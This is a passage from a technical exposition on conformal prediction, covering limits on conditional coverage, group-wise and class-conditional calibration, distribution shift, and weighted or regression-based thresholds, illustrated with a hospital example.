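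Other proofs make the alteration smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues mix into the population a tiny probability of one particular pair (x, y), which makes x an atom whose outcome is always y. Their result holds for every input instead of almost every one. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, change the outcomes at a single nonatomic input. The calibration set contains that input with probability zero, so the distribution of the data does not change. They treat excluding an outcome from the prediction set as rejecting a hypothesis, and conclude that a valid test has no power here, meaning it rejects a false hypothesis no more often than it is allowed to reject a true one.

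The bound can't be improved, because a rule that outputs the set of all outcomes with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise attains it. On average, any method with the distribution-free guarantee is at least as uninformative as this rule.

Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the theorem applies to every distribution with nonatomic inputs, not just to badly behaved ones. A method that guarantees coverage at every input therefore cannot give narrow intervals when outcomes vary smoothly with the input and very wide ones only when they jump. A sample of 1,000 patients from a smooth population looks just like a sample of 1,000 from a population with a jump in some tiny region, so the method has to give uselessly wide intervals for both.

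An assumption that excludes such jumps can make exact coverage possible. Tibshirani and colleagues give the familiar example of linear regression in which the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread at every input. Let β̂ be the estimated coefficients, σ̂ the estimated standard deviation of the noise and **X** the table of past inputs. The textbook interval

xᵀβ̂ ± t · σ̂ · √( 1 + xᵀ(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹x ),

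where t comes from Student's t distribution, then has exactly 90% coverage at each x. The coverage depends on the model being right. Lei and Wasserman fitted a regression of this kind to about 400 cars, predicting gallons of fuel per mile from horsepower. Overall coverage was close to the 90% target, but the noise was uneven, so the intervals were too wide for cars with low horsepower and too narrow for powerful ones.

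### Inputs that repeat

The theorem does not apply to atoms, which are inputs with positive probability. If enough calibration patients share the new patient's exact input, a method can use those patients alone to produce intervals that are both valid and narrow.

However, rare atoms are nearly as difficult as nonatomic inputs. Suppose an input has probability p, and we change the outcomes only at that input. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, none of the n calibration patients has this input. The same argument then shows that every outcome y belongs to the prediction set with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ − α. If this bound is positive, the set's expected length is still infinite. For 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, that happens at any input shared by fewer than about 0.23% of patients. Hospital records are easily detailed enough to have inputs this rare. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms have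 more than a million possible combinations, so nearly all of them must fall below this threshold.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies intervals for a different target, the mean outcome at each input, and requires them to contain that mean on average over inputs. It examines the range of cases between repeated and unrepeated inputs. When the effective number of distinct inputs is far above n², a sample will probably contain no repeats, and the inputs behave as if they were nonatomic. The hospital's 1,000 patients form 499,500 pairs, so with ten million equally likely inputs the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.05. With fewer distinct inputs, a few matches can be informative. Intervals for the mean can shrink towards zero length as n grows, even when there are more distinct inputs than patients and most inputs never appear in the data.

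### Coverage in every large subgroup

Since coverage cannot be guaranteed at every input, Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee that allows poor coverage in rare groups. For a chosen fraction δ, it requires coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least δ of the population. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the condition for every δ above zero gives input-conditional coverage. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee would apply to the hospital's subgroup of 100 patients and to every other group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, even if no one had identified that group.

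An easy way to guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least δ of the population is to aim for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ instead of 1 − α. Even if every miss falls inside one such group, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α.

This makes everyone's interval wider. With α = δ = 0.1, the hospital needs 99% marginal coverage, so it uses the 991st smallest calibration score instead of the 901st. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the interval grows by 57%, from ±1.645σ to ±2.576σ.

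Barber and colleagues then proved that essentially nothing shorter will do. Let L_P(1 − a) be the shortest average length that sets with marginal coverage 1 − a could have if their designer knew the distribution P exactly. For every P with nonatomic inputs, a method that keeps the subgroup promise for all distributions has an average length of at least

inf over c between 0 and 1 of [ (1 − α)/(1 − cα) ] · L_P(1 − cαδ).

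Setting c = 1 gives the length of the easy solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a variant that sometimes outputs the empty set. It builds sets with the higher marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, which cover at least 1 − cα of every large group, and outputs them with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), so coverage of every large group is still at least 1 − α. In the bell-curve example, this variant gives longer intervals on average. At c = 0.5, the intervals extend ±2.807σ and appear 94.7% of the time, for an average of ±2.659σ. The average length is smallest at c = 1, so any method with this guarantee must produce intervals that average at least ±2.576σ.

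The reason is that the guarantee extends to groups that nobody could identify in advance. Barber and colleagues show that a method with this guarantee must also reach 90% coverage in any set of input–outcome pairs with probability at least δ. One such set is the tenth of patients whose outcomes lie furthest from their predictions, which in the bell-curve example means beyond ±1.645σ. The method must cover 90% of these patients too, so those it misses can make up at most 1% of all patients. An interval of fixed width around the prediction must then extend to ±2.576σ.

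A guarantee about inputs extends to outcomes. Suppose we draw a pool of a billion patients from the population and treat it as a population of its own. Its members all have different inputs, so a list of the inputs of the hundred million with the most extreme outcomes defines a group using inputs alone, and the promise applies to it. When the hospital draws 1,001 patients from the pool, the chance of drawing anyone twice is about 0.05%, so the sample is almost indistinguishable from one drawn from the original population. Coverage in the pool therefore carries over to the original population, up to an error that vanishes as the pool grows.

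### Restricting which subgroups count

Barber and colleagues point out that patients would usually want good coverage among people similar to themselves. A list of a hundred million unrelated patients is not such a group, so the researchers require coverage only within groups from a class chosen in advance, and they still ignore groups smaller than δ. The class might contain a few age bands, or every "ball" of patients within some distance of a given patient.

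They show that a modified split conformal method provides this guarantee for any class. It computes a separate threshold for each group that contains the new patient and uses the largest. To allow for chance, it includes groups with fewer calibration patients than expected. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is 63 instead of 100. It also raises each threshold a little. In a group with 100 calibration patients, it uses the 92nd smallest score, while ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 91st. A rich class can make the largest threshold computationally infeasible to find and the intervals very wide.

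The relevant measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of groups shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group in the class contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, the class of all age bands has dimension 2. Given patients aged 30 and 60, there are bands that contain neither, only the younger, only the older, or both. But given three patients of different ages, no band contains the youngest and the oldest without the one in between. With d numerical inputs, the class of all balls and the class of all half-spaces both have dimension d + 1. A half-space contains the patients for whom some weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cutoff.

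If the class can shatter almost every set of 2n + 2 points, the full lower bound still applies despite the restriction. The number comes from the pool argument: a pool of n + 1 patients with extreme outcomes and n + 1 others is enough to supply all the cases, and such a class always has a group that separates the two kinds. Because the cases are drawn from this small pool without replacement, they are exchangeable but not independent. The result therefore applies to methods that guarantee coverage for all exchangeable data, a stronger requirement than guaranteeing it for i.i.d. data. Under the i.i.d. requirement, Barber and colleagues could prove the same conclusion only for dimensions far above n². For the hospital, 2n + 2 is 2,002 and n² is one million. The class of all balls reaches dimension 2,002 only when the hospital records at least 2,001 numerical variables per patient.

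At the other extreme, their method gives intervals of nearly optimal length when the VC dimension is well below δn/log²n. This result assumes that errors have the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution at every input and that the model's predictions approach the true means. Under those assumptions, ordinary split conformal intervals would already have nearly correct coverage everywhere, so the result shows that the extra protection adds little length when it is unnecessary. Without those assumptions, a patient's interval approximates the widest one required by any sufficiently large group containing that patient.

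The gap between the two regimes is wide. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, δn/log²n is about 2, so even the class of all age bands is not well below it. With a million calibration cases it would be about 520. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but for most classes that a hospital with 1,000 calibration cases might choose, the theory does not establish whether short intervals are possible.

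### How fast coverage errors can shrink

Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, asked how accurately any method can reach the target across a class of groups. They evaluate the sets from one calibration set at a time, because averaging over calibration sets would give a perfect score to the rule that outputs everything or nothing. Their measure is the largest value, over all functions w in a class, of

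E[ w(X) · ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α) ) ],

where w is +1 for some patients and −1 for the rest, and 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. If the class has VC dimension d, then for any way of choosing the thresholds there is a distribution for which the expected error is at least a constant times

√( dα(1 − α)/n ),

provided that n is large compared with d/(α(1 − α)). The bound holds even though their distributions are well behaved, with scores whose density at each input is continuous and stays between fixed limits.

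The proof places all patients at d input values that the class can shatter. Choosing the thresholds then means estimating d separate quantiles from about n/d cases each. For ten equal groups in the hospital, the formula gives 3 percentage points, ignoring the constant, which matches the standard deviation of coverage when a split conformal threshold is computed from 100 patients. Doubling the number of groups at the same error requires twice as many calibration patients, and halving the error for the same number of groups requires four times as many.

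Areces and colleagues show that quantile regression, which fits a threshold that varies with the input, achieves this rate, with an error of order √(d/n) plus a term that shrinks faster as n grows. Making the sets more flexible by allowing a lower as well as an upper limit on the score improves the best possible rate by at most a constant factor.

They also prove a lower bound on the error in estimating how miscalibrated existing predicted probabilities are. For a class of VC dimension d, this error cannot shrink faster than d^(1/4)/√n. Multiplying d by 16 doubles this bound and quadruples the corresponding bound for coverage.

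### Smoothness and uncertified coverage

The impossibility proof relies on a population in which outcomes change abruptly in a tiny region. If outcomes vary smoothly with the input, one patient's outcome is informative about patients with similar inputs. Lei and Wasserman therefore divide the input space into small cells and calibrate separately within each. The coverage guarantee within each cell is distribution-free. Under smoothness assumptions, coverage at every input also approaches the target as n grows and the cells shrink. In their simulation with 1,000 cases and ten cells, a band calibrated on all cases covered too often at low inputs and too rarely at high ones. The cell-by-cell band was larger but had about the right coverage throughout.

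Convergence can be very slow. In the usual case, the mismatch between their band and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to

( log n / n )^( β/(β(d + 2) + 1) ),

where d is the number of input variables and β measures how smooth the outcome's density is. They prove that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. With β = 1 and one input variable, halving the mismatch achieved with 1,000 cases takes about 23,000 cases. With ten variables it takes about 20 million. Lei and Wasserman themselves call their bands unsuitable for problems with many inputs.

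More structured models can partly avoid this problem if their structure is right. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the average gap between coverage at an input and the target by a multiple of the sum of two terms. One shrinks like the cube root of (log n)/n. The other depends on how well the best threshold function in the chosen family approximates the true one, and more data do not reduce it.

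Coverage at individual inputs can still be good, because the theorems limit what a method can guarantee for every distribution, and a given hospital has only one. If its prediction errors have the same distribution at every input, ordinary split conformal intervals have about 90% coverage for every patient, but the hospital cannot certify this from 1,000 patients without further assumptions. Colombo suggests using the variance of coverage across inputs as a practical measure of how close a method comes to conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues asked whether a guarantee could adapt to the data, holding for very small groups when the distribution is well behaved and only marginally when it is not.

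## Getting coverage within separate groups or classes

A hospital with 90% coverage on average may have only 45% coverage among the tenth of its patients for whom the model predicts worst. If it can identify that group in advance, it can run split conformal prediction once for the group and once for everyone else. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. According to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), the name is a tribute to the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles.

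### One threshold per cell

The hospital divides all possible cases into cells so that each case belongs to exactly one. It then applies the split conformal formula to the m calibration cases in each cell and uses the resulting threshold for new patients in that cell. The threshold is the 91st smallest score in the subgroup of 100 and the 811th smallest among the other 900 patients.

Suppose a single threshold of 8 mmHg gave 95% coverage in the large group and 45% in the small one, with normally distributed errors in both. Separate thresholds would be about 6.7 mmHg for the large group and 22 mmHg for the small one. The average width would rise by only 3%, but the small group's intervals would become 2.75 times as wide. Equal coverage does not make the predictions equally useful. In *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, Zhou and Sesia (2024) see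 an advantage in larger sets, because decision-makers can tell from them that the model is less reliable for that group.

The proof of marginal coverage also works within a cell, because shuffling the patients in a cell does not change who is in it. Given which of the 1,001 patients belong to the cell, every ordering of those patients is still equally probable. Without ties, the rank argument therefore gives coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%, for the subgroup of 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee for cells that depend on the input, the outcome or both.

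The argument needs exchangeability only within each cell. If the small group grew from 10% to 20% of admissions but its patients otherwise stayed the same, separate thresholds would still give 90% coverage in both groups. With the single threshold, average coverage would drop to 85%.

### When the true label defines the cell

In classification, the outcome is a label from a finite list, and the cells can be the labels themselves. Label-conditional coverage, also called class-conditional coverage, requires

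P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | Y_{n+1} = y ) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor whose system suggests a set of possible diagnoses for each head scan. The sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but they list only common and fairly benign conditions and never include a bleed inside the skull. A guarantee of average coverage allows this as long as such bleeds are rare.

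The hospital cannot look up a new patient's cell because it doesn't yet know the label, so it tests each candidate label against the calibration patients who had that label. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients had a complication. The hospital includes "complication" in the set if the new patient's score for that outcome is no larger than the 271st smallest score among those 300. For "no complication", it uses the 631st smallest score among the other 700. The set may contain both labels, one or neither. If the patient does have a complication, the first test compares them with others who had one, so the rank argument applies, and the second test does not affect coverage.

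Vovk tested separate thresholds for each label on a spam filter, with 999 calibration messages and a 5% target error rate. With a single threshold, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. Separate thresholds brought these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. The target error rate can also differ by label, which is useful here because losing a legitimate email does more harm than letting spam through.

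Label-conditional coverage applies to patients with the same true label, not to patients who received the same set. Of 300 patients with a complication, a 90% guarantee allows 30 to get the set "no complication". If the model is weak and only 100 of the other 700 patients get that set, 30 of the 130 patients who received it (23%) will have a complication.

### The price of small cells

Each cell needs its own calibration set, so the Beta law for coverage from a single calibration set applies with m in place of n. The table divides the hospital's 1,000 patients into equal cells.

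| Cells | Patients in each | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage in a cell | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach in a given cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 84.8% |
| 50 | 20 | 19th | 6.3 points | 78.4% |
| 200 | 5 | None | – | Infinite intervals |

With 50 cells, each has about a 7% chance of coverage below 80%, so the hospital should expect three or four cells to fall below that level. With 200 cells, each has only five patients, which is too few for a finite threshold.

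Cells also vary in size by chance. If the 1,000 patients fall into 100 equally common cells, each cell has ten on average, but about a third will have fewer than the nine needed for a finite 90% interval. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 cases.

A hospital can end up with 200 cells by combining only a few attributes. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 cells, and adding four categories of smoking history makes 200. Zhou and Sesia give this multiplication as the main limitation of separate calibration. Protecting each attribute on its own would need fewer groups, but they would overlap, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) points out that the Mondrian method does not allow overlapping groups.

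### Pooling similar classes

Image classifiers often have hundreds of classes and few calibration images for each. Ding and colleagues tested a single threshold on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Average coverage was 89.8%, but it was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. Their remedy, clustered conformal prediction, pools classes that seem to need similar thresholds:

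1. Split the calibration data into one part for clustering and one for computing thresholds.
2. In the first part, summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold per cluster from all its classes together. Classes too rare to cluster get the threshold computed from all classes.

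The table shows their ImageNet results when the score is one minus the predicted probability. Each entry gives the average absolute gap between a class's coverage and 90%, then the average number of labels in a set.

| Calibration images per class | Single threshold | One threshold per class | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points; 1.9 labels | 7.7 points; 354 labels | 4.9 points; 2.5 labels |
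| 20 | 5.2 points; 1.9 labels | 5.4 points; 23 labels | 3.9 points; 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3 points; 1.9 labels | 3.4 points; 5.1 labels | 3.1 points; 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2 points; 1.9 labels | 2.8 points; 4.2 labels | 2.8 points; 2.7 labels |

With an average of ten images per class, roughly a third of classes would have fewer than nine and so appear in every set, which would account for most of the 354 labels. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, clustering at around 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once even the rarest class has about 100. The results also depend on the score. When the score was the sum of the predicted probabilities of the true label and every label ranked above it, a single threshold had a gap of only 2.6 points, but the sets averaged 26 labels.

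Clustering guarantees 90% coverage within each cluster, but no longer within each class. A cluster of two equally common classes could have 100% coverage in one and 80% in the other. Ding and colleagues prove that coverage in each clustered class is at least 1 − α − ε if, for any two classes in a cluster, the proportions of scores below any given threshold differ by at most ε. But estimating ε well requires many examples of each class, and clustering is used because such examples are scarce. Classes too rare to cluster have no guarantee of their own.

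*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) examines 300 ImageNet classes with no calibration images. At equal average set size, clustering did not improve coverage of the worst class over a single threshold. A new method raised it by 5.8 points (uncertainty interval 0.6 to 11.0).

### Failing classes behind a good average

Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured class coverage when the calibration data differ from the test data. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Sharma and Dutta computed thresholds for a 90% coverage target from half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They then applied the thresholds to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each of the same 1,000 classes.

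Average coverage was about 86% for all three models, but coverage in the worst class was zero. The lowest of 1,000 estimates will look low by chance even if every class has the right coverage, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class. Only 2.5% of the simulations had any class below about 70%, whereas 10–12% of classes fell below that level on the sketches. Larger versions of the models were more accurate, but the share of classes below that level hardly changed.

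They then tried several repairs. The results below are for CLIP.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold from photographs | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| One threshold per class from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Clustered thresholds from photographs | 83% | 0% | 30 |
| One threshold per class from labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39 |

Thresholds from photographs failed because the classes that are hard to recognise in photographs are mostly not the ones that are hard in sketches. Across classes, CLIP's coverage on sketches correlated at 0.70 with its accuracy on sketches but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Even a 99.9% target, which gave sets of 453 labels, raised the worst class's coverage to only 31%. Labelled sketches helped, but with 15 per class the worst class still had only 50–55% coverage.

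Such failures can occur without a shift in the data. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated and tested CLIP on photographs of 196 car models, coverage averaged 90% but was 18% for the worst class. In a simulation, noise alone lowered the worst class's coverage to 56%.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that separate thresholds from the old data sometimes transfer. Each arrow in this table goes from the result with a single threshold to the result with one threshold per class, both set on the old data.

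| Change between calibration and use | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88% → 88% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Human actions, different dataset and sensor | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Household objects, clip art to photographs | 98% → 97% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| 345 object classes, sketches to photographs | 97% → 95% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

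In the last row, coverage rose for the worst class, but average coverage over the worst tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%. The old thresholds alone did not show which of these outcomes would occur.

Han and colleagues also prove that if the shift can take any form, no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs can determine the right thresholds. Suppose the hospital sends its model to a clinic and receives the clinic's patient records without outcomes. The model assigns low risks to patients in group A and high risks to those in group B. Complications might occur only in group B, or in both groups, and the records fit either case. A method without outcomes must therefore treat both cases alike. To cover complications in the second case, it has to add "complication" to the prediction sets of many group A patients, which makes those sets needlessly large in the first.

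Labels from the new population solve this problem, but many may be needed. The number of labels needed per class to bring coverage in all K classes between 90% and 90% + η, at a fixed confidence level, grows like (log K)/η². Han and colleagues show that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate. Going from 10 classes to 100 doubles the labels needed per class and multiplies the total by 20. For 95% confidence that all of 60 classes reach 90% coverage, their procedure needs at least 74 labels per class for every threshold to be finite. If classes appear in the labelled data at their natural rates, collecting 74 cases of an outcome that affects 1% of patients takes about 7,400 labelled patients.

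### Choosing the groups

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so someone has to decide which groups matter, and a group left off the list may be badly covered. When the groups come from sensitive attributes such as race or sex, researchers call the goal equalized coverage. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes equalized coverage as a pragmatic compromise between average coverage and coverage at every input.

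The hospital may choose the groups using its training data, but not using the calibration scores. Suppose it inspects those scores and puts the 100 patients with the largest errors into an "atypical" group, using criteria so narrow that almost no future patient meets them. Nearly every new patient then belongs to the other group, whose threshold is the 811th smallest of its 900 scores. Because the 100 scores removed were the largest, this is also the 811th smallest of all 1,000, so coverage is about 811/1,001, or 81%, instead of 90%. Less extreme searches cause smaller errors of the same kind. If the hospital picks out whichever group happened to have the largest errors, that group's threshold will tend to be too high and everyone else's too low.

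One safe approach is to choose the groups using some of the calibration patients and compute the thresholds from the rest, as clustered conformal prediction does. If the hospital uses 300 patients to choose the groups, about 70 patients from its small subgroup remain for computing the threshold, and the standard deviation of the subgroup's coverage rises from 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

Zhou and Sesia avoid the split for classification problems. For each candidate label, their method adds the new patient to the calibration set with that label, then holds out each of the 1,001 patients in turn and records whether a set calibrated on the others misses that patient's outcome. It selects the attribute, such as sex or age band, that contains the group with the highest miss rate, if that rate is significantly above the target. The final set combines the ordinary conformal set with the sets calibrated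 within the new patient's group for each selected attribute, so it is never smaller than the ordinary set. When the candidate label is the true one, the selection treats the new patient exactly like the others, so it does not bias the result. If every candidate label leads to the same attribute, the method guarantees 90% coverage within the groups defined by that attribute. Groups defined by other attributes have no guarantee of their own.

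## Getting coverage for overlapping groups, neighbourhoods and shifted populations

Calibrating each group separately requires groups that do not overlap. But a hospital may want 90% coverage both among women and among patients over 65, and a 70-year-old woman belongs to both groups. It may also want 90% coverage among patients similar to a particular one, or at a clinic whose patients are older than the hospital's. In each case, the hospital wants average coverage to stay at 90% after some reweighting of its population.

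### Coverage under every reweighting

Let f(X) be the weight given to a patient with input X. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, start from an equivalence. Prediction sets have coverage of exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

E[ f(X) · ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α) ) ] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is again 1 for a covered outcome and 0 for a miss. If coverage is right at every input, the second factor averages zero at each of them, and no choice of weights can change that. If coverage is too low on some set of inputs, giving those inputs weight 1 and all others weight 0 makes the expectation negative. Take the hospital with 95% coverage for nine tenths of its patients and 45% for the rest. Equal weights for everyone give zero, which is the condition for marginal coverage. Weighting only the small group gives 0.1 × (45%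 − 90%), or −4.5 percentage points.

A nonnegative f also describes a covariate shift. Patients with weight 2 become twice as common relative to patients with weight 1, while the outcome's distribution at each input stays the same. Coverage at every input is therefore equivalent to average coverage in every population that such a shift could produce.

No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions when inputs never repeat. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès therefore require the equation only for functions f in a chosen class, a condition that computer scientists call multiaccuracy. A class containing only constants gives marginal coverage. A class containing the indicator of each group on a list (1 for members, 0 for everyone else) gives coverage within every group, even if the groups overlap.

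### One regression for overlapping groups

The method replaces the single threshold of split conformal prediction with one that depends on the input. It finds this threshold by quantile regression, which minimises the "pinball" loss. For a 90% target, this loss charges 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which a score falls below it. When everyone has the same threshold, the loss is smallest with a tenth of the scores above it, and the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. For a list of groups, it works as follows:

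1. Give each group a coefficient, and let a patient's threshold be the sum of the coefficients of the groups that contain them.
2. Take a candidate outcome y for the new patient, compute its score, and add the new patient to the calibration set with that score.
3. Choose the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss over all n + 1 patients.
4. Keep y if its score is at most the fitted threshold for the new patient.

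If the coefficients were 6 mmHg for everyone, 2 for women and 3 for patients over 65, a woman over 65 would have a threshold of 11 mmHg. As the candidate's score rises, it crosses from inside the set to outside only once, so the hospital can find the cutoff with a short search instead of refitting the regression for every possible outcome.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, adding a small multiple of any f in the class to the threshold cannot reduce the loss. If no score lies exactly on the fitted threshold ĝ, this implies

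Σ f(X_i) · ( 1{S_i ≤ ĝ(X_i)} − (1 − α) ) = 0,

where S_i is the score of patient i and the sum runs over all n + 1 patients. When the candidate outcome is the true one, the regression treats the new patient exactly like the others. By exchangeability, all n + 1 terms then have the same expectation, so each has expectation zero, including the new patient's.

In practice some scores do lie exactly on the fitted threshold, because a regression with d coefficients typically passes through about d of them. Counting these patients as covered raises coverage slightly. If the scores have a continuous distribution and the list contains |𝒢| groups, coverage within a group G is at least 1 − α and at most

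1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

Suppose the hospital lists 20 groups, each with a tenth of the population. With 1,000 calibration patients, the excess could be as much as 20/100.1, or about 20 percentage points, so the upper limit is above 100% and is uninformative. With 10,000 patients, the excess is at most about 2 points. The 90% lower limit holds in both cases, but the smaller sample gives the hospital no assurance that the intervals aren't wider than necessary.

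Randomisation removes the excess coverage. Solving the regression produces a number η for each patient, which is −α if the patient's score lies below the threshold, 1 − α if it lies above, and a value in between if it lies exactly on it. The sum of f(X_i)η_i over all patients is zero for every f in the class, even when some scores lie on the threshold. The randomised method draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α and keeps the candidate outcome if η is below U, which happens with probability 1 − α − η. The expected coverage error weighted by f is therefore −E[f(X)η] = 0, so coverage in every group is exactly 90% for any distribution and sample size.

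The advantage over separate calibration is that the number of groups is the sum of the numbers of categories, not their product. The sexes, age bands, ethnic groups and smoking categories that made 200 separate cells make only 16 overlapping groups. With 16 groups, coverage in a group containing a fifth of the patients is between 90% and 98% even without randomisation. However, the guarantee does not extend to combinations of groups. Suppose women over 65 and men under 65 have 80% coverage, women under 65 and men over 65 have 100%, and all four combinations are equally common. Coverage is then exactly 90% among women, men, older patients and younger patients.

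*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same regression without anyone having to specify the groups. An audit model first estimates how reliable the classifier is at each input. Splitting these estimates at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives six partly overlapping groups, one below and one above each value. The regression then sets the thresholds using a second part of the calibration data.

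### A single calibration set, and groups that depend on the outcome

The guarantee for overlapping groups averages over calibration sets. Jung and colleagues had earlier run the same regression without the new patient and proved a bound for a single calibration set. The bound shrinks slowly, like the fourth root of d(log n)/n. In simulations by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, coverage was noticeably too low without the new patient when there were five or ten coefficients per 100 calibration cases, while including the new patient kept it close to 90% from one calibration set to the next. Adding the new patient serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the split conformal formula.

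Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, improve the rate for the plain regression to √(d/n), which matches the lower bound that Areces and colleagues proved. They also let the weights depend on both the input and the outcome, so the threshold becomes a function of the input and the candidate outcome. A hospital could then ask for 90% coverage among patients over 65 and among patients who have a complication, even though these groups overlap and it cannot yet tell whether a new patient is in the second. Group membership can also be fractional, which helps if the hospital doesn't record ethnicity but can estimate its probability from other information.

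The method is fast because it is fitted once for all future patients, but its explicit bound is weak in small samples. The bound on the weighted coverage error holds with probability 95% over calibration sets and includes a term of 0.9 × √(2 log(80)/n), which is 8.4 percentage points at n = 1,000. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the weighted error is a tenth of the error in the group's coverage, so this term alone would allow the group's coverage to be off by 84 points.

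### Reporting coverage when the class is too rich

If the hospital wants good coverage near every possible patient, the class must include a bump-shaped weight centred at each input. A regression with n + 1 or more coefficients can fit every score exactly, and the prediction set then includes every outcome. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès therefore penalise the flexible part of the threshold, g_K, which they define using a kernel K(x, x′), a weight that decreases with the distance between two inputs. The penalty is λ times the squared norm of g_K, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

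Coverage is no longer exactly 90% under every reweighting, but the regression itself shows how far off it is. For patients weighted by their closeness to an input x, coverage is approximately

1 − α − 2λ · ĝ_K(x) / (average of K(x, X_i) over the calibration set).

The penalty keeps the flexible part from moving the threshold far enough, so coverage is below 90% where the flexible part raises the threshold and above 90% where it lowers it. The proof that this estimate is accurate needs some regularity conditions on the scores, so the accuracy result is not fully distribution-free.

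They tested this on US data, predicting each community's violent crime rate from its demographics, with 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The class contained the unpenalised population shares of four racial groups and a penalised kernel over all the inputs. Across 200 random splits, split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage only on average, while the new method also reached it when communities were weighted by each racial share. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest share of each group, which the class did not explicitly include. They estimated that coverage was too low in older communities and too high in those with high median incomes. At two inputs they examined closely, the estimates matched the coverage on the test data.

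Their second experiment used microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images came from 51 laboratory runs with slightly different conditions. Treating each run as a group would have made it impossible to make predictions for images from an unknown run. The researchers instead trained a model to guess the run from the image and used its predicted probabilities as the functions in the class. Split conformal coverage varied widely between runs and cell types, while the new method's coverage was close to 90% in all of them.

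When they enlarged the class by adding inputs unrelated to the outcome, the sets became longer and the largest coverage error for a single calibration set grew, although average coverage hardly changed.

### When the shift is known

Sometimes only one reweighting matters, such as the difference between the hospital's patients and those of a particular clinic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore marginal coverage when the shift is known. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common input x is in the new population than in the old. The method gives calibration patient i the weight

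w(X_i) / ( w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(X_{n+1}) ),

and gives the new patient's own weight to an infinite score. The threshold is the 90% quantile of this weighted distribution. With equal weights, this is split conformal prediction. The ratio need only be known up to a constant factor, since the constant cancels. But every kind of patient in the new population must also occur in the old one.

Suppose the hospital's small group grows from 10% to 20% of admissions. Its members get weight 2 and everyone else gets 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With the normally distributed errors from before, weighting raises the threshold from 8 to about 10.1 mmHg and brings average coverage back from 85% to 90%. Coverage is then about 99% in the large group and 55% in the small one. The regression with an indicator for each group would keep coverage at 90% in both, as would separate thresholds.

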